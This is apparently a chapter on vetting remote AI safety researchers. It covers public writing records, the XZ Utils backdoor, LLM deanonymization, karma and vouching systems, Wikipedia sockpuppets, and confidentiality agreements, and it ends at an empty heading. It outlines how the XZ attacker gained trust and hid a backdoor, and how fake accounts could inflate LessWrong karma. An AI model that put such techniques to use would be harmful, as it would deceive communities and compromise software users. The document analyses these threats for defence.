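A public writing record gives its strongest evidence about skill, because an employer can run the code, check the proof or repeat the experiment without trusting the author. The employer should still ask the applicant to talk through some of the work live, since a co-author or a language model may have done the hard part. Skill is not evidence of honesty, and it can increase the damage a spy does.

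Years of public posts are moderately good evidence of someone's views. The oldest posts are the strongest evidence, because the author probably wrote them before having any reason to impress this employer. If someone has argued since 2019 that staff should leak AI companies' secrets, that is some evidence of how they might treat a confidentiality agreement. But a spy can keep up a cover story for years, and honest people change their minds. A change of view is worrying only if it is sudden and the author can't explain it.

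A record can also show how someone handles hazardous details. For example, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* how often language models could identify pseudonymous authors, but withhold the prompts and tools they used. Readers can usually notice a dangerous detail only if the author published it, so they will miss most cases of such restraint. A spy also has good reason to be careful in public. The record is more useful for spotting careless people, who don't try to hide their carelessness and who cause most insider incidents.

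Years of public writing under one name, including replies to critics and joint work with known people, are fairly good evidence of a persistent identity. A hurried impostor with a month-old profile would lack such a record and be easier to spot. The record doesn't prove that the name is real or that only one person has used it.

A public writing record is least useful for judging whether someone would stay loyal under pressure. People write most of their posts when nobody is threatening their parents or offering them a large bribe, so the posts of someone who would give in may look just like those of someone who wouldn't. A long record may even help someone apply that pressure, since it can reveal relatives, money trouble or a grudge against an employer.

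### What it costs to fake a record

Economists call a piece of evidence a costly signal if it is reliable because faking it is too expensive. A writing record separates honest applicants from hostile ones only if this condition holds for the hostile ones:

cost of producing the record > chance that it leads to access × value of the access

Honest applicants must also find the record worth producing. Many do, because they enjoy the work, learn from it and get other jobs through it.

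Someone who only wants a salary probably wouldn't build a long public writing record to get hired. Three years of original research is a lot of work for a remote job that might last six months, and the North Korean IT workers described earlier make their money by applying for many jobs quickly.

A public writing record almost certainly can't screen out a researcher working for a state that can fund several years of work. Suppose a government pays capable researchers $200,000 a year each to publish good safety work for three years, and one in ten gets access to an unreleased model. Each success costs $6 million, or 0.6% of the $1 billion budget in the SL5 draft's benchmark. The government could also recruit someone who already has a good record and avoid paying for the years it took to build.

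Even the $6 million may be too high, because the government also gets the research. A signal is hard to fake when producing it hurts a faker more than an honest person, and useful safety research seldom hurts a foreign intelligence service. A record would be better evidence if it included work that damaged the suspected sponsor, such as exposing one of its hacking operations. Few AI safety researchers have done such work, and a patient service might accept some damage to protect a valuable agent.

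A hypothetical applicant pool contains 1,000 honest people, 100 salary-seeking impostors and 5 state agents. A three-year public writing record exists for 40% of the honest applicants, 1% of the impostors and 40% of the agents. If the employer requires a record, 400 honest people, 1 impostor and 2 agents remain. Compared with honest applicants, the likelihood ratio for having a record is 1/40 for impostors and 1 for agents, so the requirement removes nearly all the impostors but doesn't change the odds that an applicant is an agent rather than honest. It also excludes 600 honest people.

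### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented case of someone building a record of helpful work and then using it for an attack comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The case involved XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Cox (2024) reconstructs the attack from mailing lists and code archives in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

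On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch (a proposed change to the code). More patches followed, and they seem fine in hindsight. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

In April, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long. In May, another account, named Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for the delays and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. When Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer, Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems and pointed out that the project was a hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing over part of the project.

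By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

By 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan could add code directly, and the following March Jia Tan published a first release. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed what looked like a speed improvement, which later gave the backdoor a place to attach. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service that Jia Tan controlled.

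The attack began on 23 February 2024, after another fourteen months of apparently normal maintenance. Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The project's test folder had always contained odd, handmade files, so nobody was likely to examine the new ones closely. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its download package contained an altered script, missing from the public code archive, that installed the backdoor when Linux distributors built the software. On affected systems, the attacker could run any command without logging in.

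The backdoor soon caused errors in a testing tool. Jia Tan published a misleading fix on 8 March and a repaired backdoor the next day, and pressed Linux distributors to adopt the new version. Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian, a major distributor, to adopt it too. The developer Andres Freund found the backdoor and announced it on 29 March. By then it had reached development and test versions of Debian and Fedora.

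### What Jia Tan's record showed and hid

*Beneath the Mask* (2025), a retrospective study of contribution data, found that Jia Tan contributed to several projects at an unusual frequency and pace, starting almost as soon as the account existed. But open-source maintainers usually welcome newcomers who work unusually hard, and screening for pace would mostly flag enthusiasts.

More than one person may also have been behind the name Jia Tan. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) describes an analysis of Jia Tan's writing by features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary. Two clusters fit the text best, and the first style returned around the time of the final backdoor. This is suggestive at best, because the method sorts text into however many groups the analyst chooses, and one person may write differently when answering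 a bug report than when announcing a release.

Most of the record contained no warning signs because most of the work was real. According to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), only eight of Jia Tan's commits, or saved changes to the code, were malicious. Looking for outside tampering would not have helped either, because the attacker was the person "legitimately authorized" to publish the software, as the security executive Feross Aboukhadijeh told Duo.

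The record also did not show who Jia Tan was. In a mailing-list discussion hosted by the security project Openwall (2024), participants tried to infer a location from the times of Jia Tan's activity. The activity tended to stop at about 17:00 UTC, which best fitted an office day in time zones that were mostly over the Atlantic. One participant observed that a time zone is much easier to fake than working hours, but the discussion did not establish a firm location. Soon after the discovery, The Intercept (2024) described the operation as sophisticated and meticulous, but there was no sign then whether a state, a group or a lone developer had run it. More than two years later, BTW Media still found nothing in the public record that established who held the account.

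XZ Utils is a fair test of relying on a record alone, and that approach failed. Collin had worked closely with Jia Tan for months before granting direct access, which is more than most employers can do before they hire. The case isn't a fair test of vetting as a whole, because Collin had no security staff, no identity check and no contract, and was under pressure from what were probably fake users. Nobody knows how many similar attempts have gone unnoticed, so an employer can't use the case to estimate how common they are.

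### Machine-written records

Jia Tan built that record mostly before good chatbots were available. Language models have since made a plausible record much easier to produce. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) cites Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were machine-written. Like newspapers and academic journals, the magazine had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit submissions.

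If a decent weekly post takes ten hours to write by hand and one hour with a model, someone working 1,700 hours a year could keep up about three false identities by hand or more than thirty with the model. A state could afford either, so the bigger change is for criminals and other attackers who couldn't previously afford to fake even one record.

Machine-written text is already common. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center ran almost half a million English-language web pages through an AI detector. The data site FlowingData reports that the detector flagged 9% of a random sample, and one in three of the pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

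The share of posts classed as AI-generated varies a lot between platforms. In figures published by The Decoder, the detection company Pangram classed 41% of LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words from April to June 2026 as fully AI-generated, compared with 13% on Reddit and 10% on Substack. Many employers look up applicants on LinkedIn. Detectors make mistakes, and these figures don't measure how many people fake a record to get a job.

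Papers are getting easier to produce too. Woit's *Looks Like it is Happening…* discusses a year-on-year doubling in submissions to the preprint server arXiv, with AI as the suspected cause. One reader suggested that researchers might instead be clearing a backlog of unpublished work.

LessWrong has tightened its rules in response. Under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, first-time writers could not submit any AI text, and established users were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. The current rules, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, require authors to put AI text in a labelled block. AI text includes human writing that a model has substantially edited, but not lightly edited writing, code or research help. Software rejects posts, even from established users, if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. Moderators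 also reject about a dozen obviously machine-written posts a day.

LessWrong's moderators treat a post as testimony that the author holds a belief and can explain why. If a language model wrote a sentence, the author may not even agree with it. One commenter on the new rules described writing something yourself as a "proof-of-work" that language models greatly reduce or destroy. An employer who reads old posts for signs of character assumes that the author believed what the posts say and did the work of writing them.

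The rules make a LessWrong record somewhat better evidence than a LinkedIn one, but not proof. Under the earlier policy, a commenter who handled new submissions said that AI text had already become much harder to recognise and expected detection to fail within months. A spy with enough time can also rewrite a model's draft by hand. Detectors may catch honest researchers who write in their second or third language and use a model to polish their English, and remote applicants are more likely than most to do this.

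The age of a writing record is harder to fake than its volume. Posts from before late 2022 can't have been written with ChatGPT, and even a well-funded attacker needs three years to build a three-year record. An employer can give extra weight to these older posts if an independent web archive confirms the date, since many blogs let the author set any date. This favours older researchers, and an attacker can get around it by buying or renting an old account. For newer work, an unscripted conversation about why the author made certain choices is probably better evidence than the text.

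### Proving who owns an account

An applicant might claim someone else's good record, particularly if the author is pseudonymous. The simplest test is for the employer to invent a random phrase and ask the applicant to post it from the author's account within about an hour. For code, the applicant can add the phrase to a project they control, or sign it with a cryptographic key they published years ago. For a paper, the applicant can reply from the email address printed on it.

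The phrase a candidate posts to prove they own an account should include a few words such as "confirming my job application". An impostor could contact the real owner with some excuse and ask them to post the phrase, and those words would make an honest owner suspicious. If the account is pseudonymous, a public post could reveal the owner's identity. A private message from that account to the employer's account on the same forum works just as well.

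These tests all establish who controls the account today, but not who wrote the posts. The owner of a rented account, like those the North Korean workers use, will post any phrase on request. To check authorship, the employer can ask about an old argument in the comments, request early drafts and messages with co-authors, or contact a co-author through an address it found independently. Someone who rented the account last month will struggle with these checks, but a real author who is lending their name to someone else will not.

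### How governments read public posts

Official vetting already uses this kind of evidence. A 2016 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, lets clearance investigators collect public social media posts. Collecting them is optional, as ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016) explains. The directive, *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), requires the applicant's signed consent first. Investigators may not ask for passwords or send friend requests to see private posts. According to *Social Media on the SF-86*, the consent lasts as long as the person holds the sensitive position.

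Britain's guidance is narrower. UKSV's *Vetting explained* mentions checking whether civil and crown servants' public posts are consistent with the civil service code. US visa officers go further than either. Since 15 December 2025 they have reviewed the online presence of everyone applying for an H-1B skilled-worker visa, as they already did for students and exchange visitors. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025) tells these applicants to make all their social media profiles public.

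Officials who vet people for security clearances mostly look for reasons to refuse someone, whereas an AI safety organisation might read a public writing record for reasons to trust them. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires investigators to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to verify that a damaging post belongs to the applicant, and forbids them to refuse anyone solely on uncorroborated posts. An employer that gives credit for good posts needs to check who wrote them just as strictly, because applicants have a motive to claim posts they didn't write.

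### Identifying pseudonymous authors

An employer might also be tempted to look for accounts that an applicant hasn't mentioned. Lermen and colleagues show that this has become cheap. They removed the direct identifiers from the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then tested whether a language model could identify them. They report that it named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. About 90% of its answers were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

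In a second experiment, the researchers matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and tuned the system so that 99% of its answers were right. It still found 45% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that didn't use language models. They also tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had released. The model named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct, though they couldn't fully verify them.

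These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against people who try to stay hidden. The Hacker News users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so they may have been less guarded. The researchers roughly estimate that with a million candidates, their best system would still find about 35% of matches, with 90% of its answers correct. They conclude that a pseudonym no longer gives meaningful protection.

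The results give little support for using such tools in vetting. Every user in the Hacker News test had a real identity for the model to find, but many job applicants have no secret account. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have one, and the tool finds 67 of those and picks the wrong account for 7. If it also picks an account for 7% of the other 900, it makes 63 more mistakes. About half of its matches would then attribute a stranger's posts to an applicant, who might never learn why they were rejected.

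The larger danger is to the researchers. A government could identify a pseudonymous critic who lives within its reach, or find out which anonymous forum user works on model safeguards and then befriend or threaten them. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could use the technique to pick out important employees and build rapport with them online. An employer's file linking real names to pseudonyms would be useful to the same people. Employers should therefore consider only accounts that applicants volunteer, and record that they verified an account without keeping its name. If the risk leads researchers to write less, future employers will have less evidence about them.

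### Rewarding agreement

A reader who judges character from essays may simply prefer people who agree with them. Someone at a safety organisation who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will tend to see an author who shares that fear as thoughtful and responsible, and a sceptic as careless. This is unfair to the sceptic and bad for security. An infiltrator can learn the organisation's opinions from its website and repeat them, while an honest applicant has less reason to do so. Agreement may therefore be slightly more common among hostile applicants than honest ones, which would make it weak evidence against the author.

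An organisation can reduce this bias by choosing its questions before anyone reads the record. Did the author correct mistakes when someone pointed them out? Did they describe opposing arguments in a way their opponents would accept? Did they leave out details that could help an attacker? A second reader who disagrees with the author's conclusions can answer the same questions separately. If the two sets of answers differ widely, that suggests at least one reader is scoring the author's opinions.

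Some of the bias will remain, because people disagree about what counts as hazardous. A researcher who believes in publishing security flaws quickly, so that everyone can fix them, may look reckless to a reader who would have kept them private. The employer can make a hiring decision without settling that argument. It can ask whether the researcher would follow its disclosure rules while disagreeing with them, and look in the record for a time when they did so with someone else's rules.

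## Vouching and forum reputation

An applicant writes their own record, so an employer may also want to know what other people think of them. Forum reputation is the standing other users give an author through votes, replies, citations and invitations. A vouch is a trusted person's statement that someone else can be trusted. It should be better evidence than forum reputation, because the person vouching loses some credibility if the applicant turns out to be a spy, while a voter loses nothing.

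### Karma on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma is the total score of everything they have written. The site asks people to upvote what they want to see more of. Votes from users with more karma count for more. The table gives some of the weights that jimrandomh and others have listed on the site. Users cast a strong vote by holding the button down instead of clicking it.

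| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 9 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 13 points |
| 500,000 | 2 points | 16 points |

On LessWrong, one strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma counts as much as normal votes from nine newcomers. The site does this because it holds that people who have earned the community's respect should have more influence than new accounts. The drawback is that people with popular views get more say over what becomes popular.

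An employer can't learn much from a candidate's total karma. Someone with 3,000 karma may have written 20 admired essays or 1,000 comments that scored three points each. LessWrong also tells users to vote on each post or comment, not on its author, so karma isn't meant as a judgment of the person.

Karma mostly measures how much readers liked someone's writing and provides almost no evidence of their discretion. A researcher gets no votes for deleting a dangerous paragraph before posting. If anything, researchers get votes for telling readers something new.

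The AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for specialists run by the same team, also selects its members. It had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum, which has its own karma. Even people who work on AI alignment professionally usually can't join until several members are excited about their work. After an applicant complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the administrators replied that they accept almost no applications.

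Forum membership is better evidence than a karma total, because someone has considered the person individually. But members are trusted to pick good posts, which doesn't require them to keep secrets.

Fake accounts can also inflate karma. Suppose an attacker opens 20 accounts on LessWrong, and each posts a comment that the other 19 vote up. Every account now has 19 karma, enough for a strong vote worth two points. After three more rounds, this time with strong votes, every account has 133 karma and a strong vote worth three points, without a vote from any honest reader. LessWrong forbids this, and its moderators can reverse the votes. However, an employer who sees only the total can't tell whether it includes fake votes that the moderators missed.

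### Trust as a network

One defence against fake votes is to weight each vote by who cast it. Volunteers built a prototype, described in *EigenKarma*, that gives each user their own trust scores for other people instead of giving each person one public score. When a user votes for someone's work, the user's trust in that person rises a little, and their trust in the people that person has voted for rises by less. Votes from people the user doesn't trust, directly or indirectly, have no effect on these scores, however many there are.

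Trust should weaken with each link in a chain of vouching because mistakes accumulate. If each person judges correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three judgements in a chain of three are right only about 73% of the time.

A simplified version shows why the source of a vouch matters more than the number of people vouching. The London organisation from the earlier examples gives one trusted staff member a score of 1. Everyone passes on half their score, split equally among the people they vouch for. The staff member vouches for applicant A and for a professor.

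| Applicant | Vouchers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The staff member | 0.25 |
| B | The professor | 0.125 |
| C | 200 fake accounts that C controls | 0 |

Suppose C tricks the professor into vouching for one of the fake accounts as well as for B. The fake account gets 0.0625. If it vouches for C directly, C gets about 0.03. If it vouches for the other 199 accounts and they vouch for C, C gets only about 0.016, because the extra step halves the trust again. C would get more by winning over the professor directly, and more still by winning over the staff member.

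The splitting rule is essential because if each voucher could pass half their score to every person they vouched for, the same trick with 199 accounts would give C a score above 12, far more than the staff member's. But splitting also halves B's score when the professor vouches for someone else, even though nothing about B has changed.

*EigenKarma* suggests that grantmakers could start from a group of researchers they trust and see which candidates score highly, though it doesn't propose this as a replacement for due diligence. One objection is that newcomers start with no links, so nobody sees their work.

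Privacy is a bigger problem for security work, because attackers could use a map of who trusts whom to pick targets at an AI safety organisation. In the prototype, anyone could open a blank account, vote for one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. Someone involved in the project conceded that an attacker might use this to find a trusted contact to compromise.

### Wikipedia's trusted volunteers

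Wikipedia gives some volunteers access to private user data based largely on their work online. Some of these "functionaries" can see technical data, such as internet addresses, that may link several accounts to one person. According to Wikipedia's functionaries page, they need approval from the Arbitration Committee, a panel of experienced editors, or from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, and must sign a confidentiality agreement. The committee's *Arbitration Committee/CheckUser and Oversight/Rolling appointments* lists the steps as a questionnaire, vetting by the committee and existing functionaries, and then a consultation with other editors.

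Administrators have less access. They can block users and read deleted pages, and other editors choose them in a public discussion. In October 2021, an account called Eostrix nearly became an administrator.

Two respected editors nominated Eostrix, an account with about 22,000 edits in two years, for Wikipedia adminship (*Requests for adminship/Eostrix*, 2021). One had earlier advised Eostrix to get more experience, and Eostrix had done so. The other knew the account from its good reports on abusive users, including "sockpuppets", extra accounts used to deceive others. Eostrix said it had registered no other accounts.

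Eostrix's request for Wikipedia adminship stood at 123 in favour and 1 against when the Arbitration Committee blocked the account as a sockpuppet of Icewhiz, a banned editor. Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues (2021), in *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded*, report that one committee member had pursued the suspicion for a long time. The committee wasn't unanimous and released little evidence. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny the link, and someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it. Members of a discussion site noticed that both accounts misspelled "albeit" as "all be it".

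Some editors then suggested running technical checks on every candidate, but others argued that such checks wouldn't have caught this one.

The deception may have taken little time. One reader estimated that 22,000 edits at two minutes each would take more than 700 hours. Another replied that most of the edits to articles were automated and that the rest took only about 48 hours. The lower estimate excludes time spent on reports and discussions, which probably did more than the article edits to win over the nominators.

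The 123 votes were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because at least five of the first 18 supporters mentioned the nominators as a reason for their support. Suppose an honest candidate is twice as likely as a hostile one to get an endorsement. Ten independent endorsements would divide the odds of hostility by 1,024. If nine of the ten people endorsed the candidate only because they trusted the first, the odds would only halve.

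A good reputation doesn't protect anyone from coercion either. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users and removed the administrator rights of 12 others after an investigation into infiltration linked to a group in mainland China. It had already withdrawn access to private data on the Chinese and Farsi Wikipedias. *Wikimedians of Mainland China were warned* (1233 and Chan, 2021) notes that even a steward, one of the most trusted volunteers, lost access. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans seven Chinese users citing "security risk"* (2021), a Foundation executive said that not everyone affected was a risk themselves. Outsiders might have recruited or extorted them because they were trusted.

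The Wikimedia Foundation's *Confidentiality agreement for nonpublic information* turned this concern into a rule. The Foundation refuses access to volunteers who live where the state blocks, or has blocked, its sites, if it believes anyone else knows where they live. The decision depends on how exposed the person is, not on their character or citizenship. The rule also favors applicants who have kept their address secret, whereas most employers would prefer that several people confirm it.

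### Bug bounties and Debian

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outside hackers to find security flaws. HackerOne says all hackers who submit reports to these programmes must verify their identity with a document and a live photo. Some companies admit only hackers who have also passed a criminal background check.

According to HackerOne's *Background Checks*, a hacker in that group must have earned at least $15,000 in bounties and reached minimum scores for the quality and impact of past reports. They must also accept stricter confidentiality terms and repeat the criminal check regularly. Unlike karma, these scores depend partly on flaws that a company has confirmed, so fake accounts can't produce them just by praising each other. The scores are still mainly evidence of skill, so HackerOne adds the other checks.

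The criminal check takes four to five days on average in the United States and seven to eight in India. HackerOne excludes people, however skilled, from 15 countries and territories where it says such checks are illegal. The list includes Iran, Israel and Hong Kong but not Kenya, so the researcher in Nairobi could qualify.

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, combines vouching with identity checks. Its *Applying to Become a Member* requires support from an existing developer who has worked with the applicant in recent months. The applicant also needs a cryptographic key that links their work to a real identity. Debian has traditionally asked applicants to meet two members in person and show them a passport or similar document. The members then sign the applicant's key.

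During the pandemic, Debian account manager Zini questioned whether this was the best test. *Keysigning in times of COVID-19* (Zini, 2020) argued that an impostor would find it much harder to work with someone online for a long time than to bring a good fake ID to a meeting. Debian now accepts endorsements from several members instead of signatures, and allows pseudonyms in some circumstances (*Key consistency checks*, 2026).

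Zini is probably right about impostors who want quick results, since most volunteers can't spot a well-made fake passport. But long collaboration didn't stop the XZ Utils attacker, whose key the project's real maintainer had signed. Requiring both collaboration and a document check would be safer, because the two tests fail in different ways.

### Secret research among people who know each other

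AI safety groups have also had to decide whom to tell about research they thought too dangerous to publish. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It feared that some ideas could help others build dangerous AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea would be safe to publish.

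Two years later, MIRI said that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By early 2024 it had shifted its main focus to policy and public communication. Outsiders had seen too little of the research to judge whether it had needed to be secret. The secrecy also made vetting harder, because a researcher who spent those years on secret projects would have little to show another employer except the word of former colleagues.

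Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a policy in July 2022 that divided information into public, private and secret. Private information could go to a defined group, and secret information only to named individuals. Naming individuals is safer than relying on a general sense of who belongs, because someone has to decide about each person, and there is a record of who knew if a secret gets out.

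In June 2023, anonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum judged Conjecture's published research to be weak, and the company disputed their account. Such disputes are hard to settle when some research is secret, because readers can't give credit for work they haven't seen. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether either policy prevented leaks.

### The FTX collapse

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much AI safety research. FTX's charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million in grants, some of it for AI safety. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

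Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement rested partly on personal vouching. In March 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, suggested to Elon Musk that Bankman-Fried might help buy Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!", according to messages later made public in a lawsuit.

Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had warned leaders of the movement in 2018 and 2019 about Bankman-Fried's conduct. The endorsements continued anyway. People probably pass on praise more readily than warnings, since a critic risks a quarrel and may have no proof. Even *EigenKarma* would probably have left out negative votes for privacy reasons.

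Defenders of the movement replied that professional investors had missed the fraud too. The venture capital firm Sequoia wrote off about $214 million, and Singapore's state investor Temasek wrote off $275 million. This is a good answer to the claim that charities should have found the missing money, but a weaker defence of vouching. Investors may also have relied on each other's judgement, and the early warnings were about character, which people who vouch for someone claim to know about.

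A law firm commissioned by Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. That addresses the suspicion of complicity, but people can vouch for a fraudster in good faith.

FTX is an imperfect test for hiring, since Bankman-Fried was a donor and the fraud concerned money. People who depend on a donor's grants have a strong motive to think well of the donor. An employer has less to lose by rejecting one applicant, so it should find warnings easier to take seriously. But it still has to ask for them, preferably in private and from people the applicant didn't suggest.

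### Who lacks vouchers

People who live near AI safety organisations don't have to seek out others who can vouch for them. A researcher in London or the San Francisco Bay Area can meet staff at talks, work in a shared office and get to know a colleague's friends. Many of these contacts know someone an employer already trusts. An administrator of the Alignment Forum once mentioned attending certain events as a route to membership, and this route also favours people who can travel to those events.

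A researcher in Nairobi may have excellent referees whom nobody in London has heard of. Self-taught researchers and people who have just changed careers may have no referees in the field. Pseudonymous authors can have many admirers who have never met them and can't confirm who they are. Fewer staff at the main organisations may be willing to vouch for someone who has publicly criticised those organisations.

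Debian has faced the same problem. Its *Identification of the Applicant*, last updated in 2020, suggests that applicants who can't find a member nearby should email the project's developers with their exact location and the closest big cities. If that fails, they can ask the membership team for help.

A missing voucher is stronger evidence of hostile intent in some places than in others. Suppose 20% of honest applicants in London lack a trusted voucher, compared with 70% of hostile ones. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so the absence deserves some attention. If the figures in Nairobi are 85% and 95%, the ratio is only about 1.1, and an employer who treats the absence as a warning sign there will mostly reject honest people.

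An employer can often build the missing link itself. It could find the Nairobi researcher's former supervisor through the university, rather than using contact details from the applicant, and ask whether anyone it trusts has worked with that supervisor. It should then ask the supervisor about specific behaviour, as in the referee interviews in the SL5 draft. A supervisor who remembers the researcher keeping unpublished results private for a year, despite pressure from a friend at a rival laboratory, provides better evidence than ten people who admire the researcher's posts.

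## Contractor and confidentiality agreements

A researcher who has kept secrets before still needs to know what a new organisation considers secret. Organisations usually state this in a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the researcher promises not to share certain information, and in a contract that sets rules for the work.

An agreement sets out which material is secret and how the researcher must handle it. It also gives the organisation dated proof that the researcher knew the rules, and a penalty to impose if they break them. Signing is no evidence of honesty, since a spy will sign as readily as anyone else.

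An NDA's definition of confidential information deserves the most care. If it covers "all information about the company", nobody can fully obey it, and researchers will guess which parts matter. With a narrower definition, such as "prompts, transcripts and scores from the biological tests, until the company publishes them", a researcher can check an email against it before sending. The NDA also helps in court, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

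The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires staff to sign agreements before they get access and again at least once a year, with stricter obligations at higher SenL levels. Remote staff can normally sign electronically, but verifying their identity matters more because of the distance. If an impostor signs under a stolen name, the real person never agreed to anything, and the company doesn't know whom to sue.

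### Clauses for remote work

Most agreements for sensitive work include some version of these clauses.

| Clause | Typical rule | What the company can check from a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Use the model only for the agreed tests | Most of it, from logs of prompts and code |
| Devices and locations | Work only on the company's laptop, in a private room in an agreed country | The laptop, but not the room |
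| Publication review | Show the company papers and posts before publishing them | Work under the researcher's own name |
| Subcontracting | Don't share a login or pass work to anyone else | Some of it, through unannounced calls and questions about the work |
| Foreign contacts | Report approaches from foreign officials or companies | Very little |
| Return of material | Return or delete everything when the contract ends | Only the company's own devices and accounts |
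| Audit | Let the company inspect devices and records | A lot if it owns the device, otherwise little |

The ban on subcontracting probably matters most for remote researchers, because they have no colleagues nearby to notice if someone else does their work. A freelancer at home might pass routine coding to a friend without seeing it as a security matter, so the contract should state explicitly that only the named person may do the work.

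The clause on devices and locations is nearly as important, partly because of export controls. A researcher with lawful access at home could commit an unlicensed export by taking the laptop on a family visit abroad. The right to audit is most useful when the company owns the laptop and already has the logs, because a contractor can wipe a personal laptop before handing it over for inspection.

The duty to return material is the hardest to verify, because researchers can't prove that they kept no copy. The company is better off keeping the material on its own servers, so there is little to return. Reporting foreign contacts also depends on the researcher's honesty. For someone who lives abroad, the company could limit the rule to people who ask about the confidential work or offer money for it.

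Publication review needs a deadline, such as 30 days, and should let the company remove only confidential details. Without those limits, the company could block a paper by never responding, or reject it because it didn't like the conclusions.

### Enforcing an agreement abroad

Suppose a company in California pays a researcher in Nairobi to test the safeguards of an unreleased model, and the researcher posts a working bypass online. The company estimates its loss at $10 million, but the researcher has $20,000 in savings.

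The company could claim damages, but it would need a Kenyan court to enforce an American judgment. Enforcement is easier if a private tribunal decides the dispute through arbitration, because Kenya and the United States have both joined the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards. Even then, the company could recover at most 0.2% of its loss, and its legal fees would probably exceed that amount.

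An injunction (a court order to stop doing something) against the researcher achieves very little once other people have copied the bypass. The contract should therefore allow the company to seek urgent orders from a local court without waiting for arbitration. An American website may also take the file down, wherever the researcher lives.

Criminal law carries heavier penalties. Under the US Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret can lead to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The Act can apply to a foreigner abroad if part of the crime took place in the United States, which might include a download from a server in California. But prosecutors must prove intent, and Kenya would have to arrest and extradite the researcher.

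The company can also end the contract and refuse to give a reference, without going to court. This works as a deterrent because a researcher with few assets may still have a valuable career ahead. A rough estimate of what a rational leaker would expect to lose is:

expected penalty = chance of identification × chance that the penalty follows × size of the penalty

If the company has a 50% chance of identifying the leaker and then a 10% chance of collecting the $20,000 in damages, the leaker's expected loss from damages is $1,000. If the leaker, once identified, has an 80% chance of losing $150,000 of future work, the expected loss from that is $60,000.

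Penalties do little to deter careless people, who don't expect to leak anything. Harsh ones may even lead someone who has sent a file to the wrong address to hide the mistake. The agreement should require contractors to report such mistakes at once and promise lenient treatment if they do. The company can then seek an injunction or change any safeguard the leak exposed while that still helps.

An angry person still thinks about consequences, though perhaps not for long. Losing future work is probably the best deterrent for someone who wants to stay in the field, but it won't deter someone who already plans to leave or believes the company has ruined their career. The threat of prison is stronger for someone who lives in or often visits a country that would extradite them.

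These penalties are least likely to deter a state-directed person, because their government can pay the damages, replace the lost income and refuse extradition. An indictment would restrict their travel, but that might matter less to an intelligence officer than to a researcher who travels to conferences. Against such a person, the agreement is mainly useful for its audit and device clauses, which give the company a clear right to look for signs of a leak and cut off access.

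### The Mythos Preview incident

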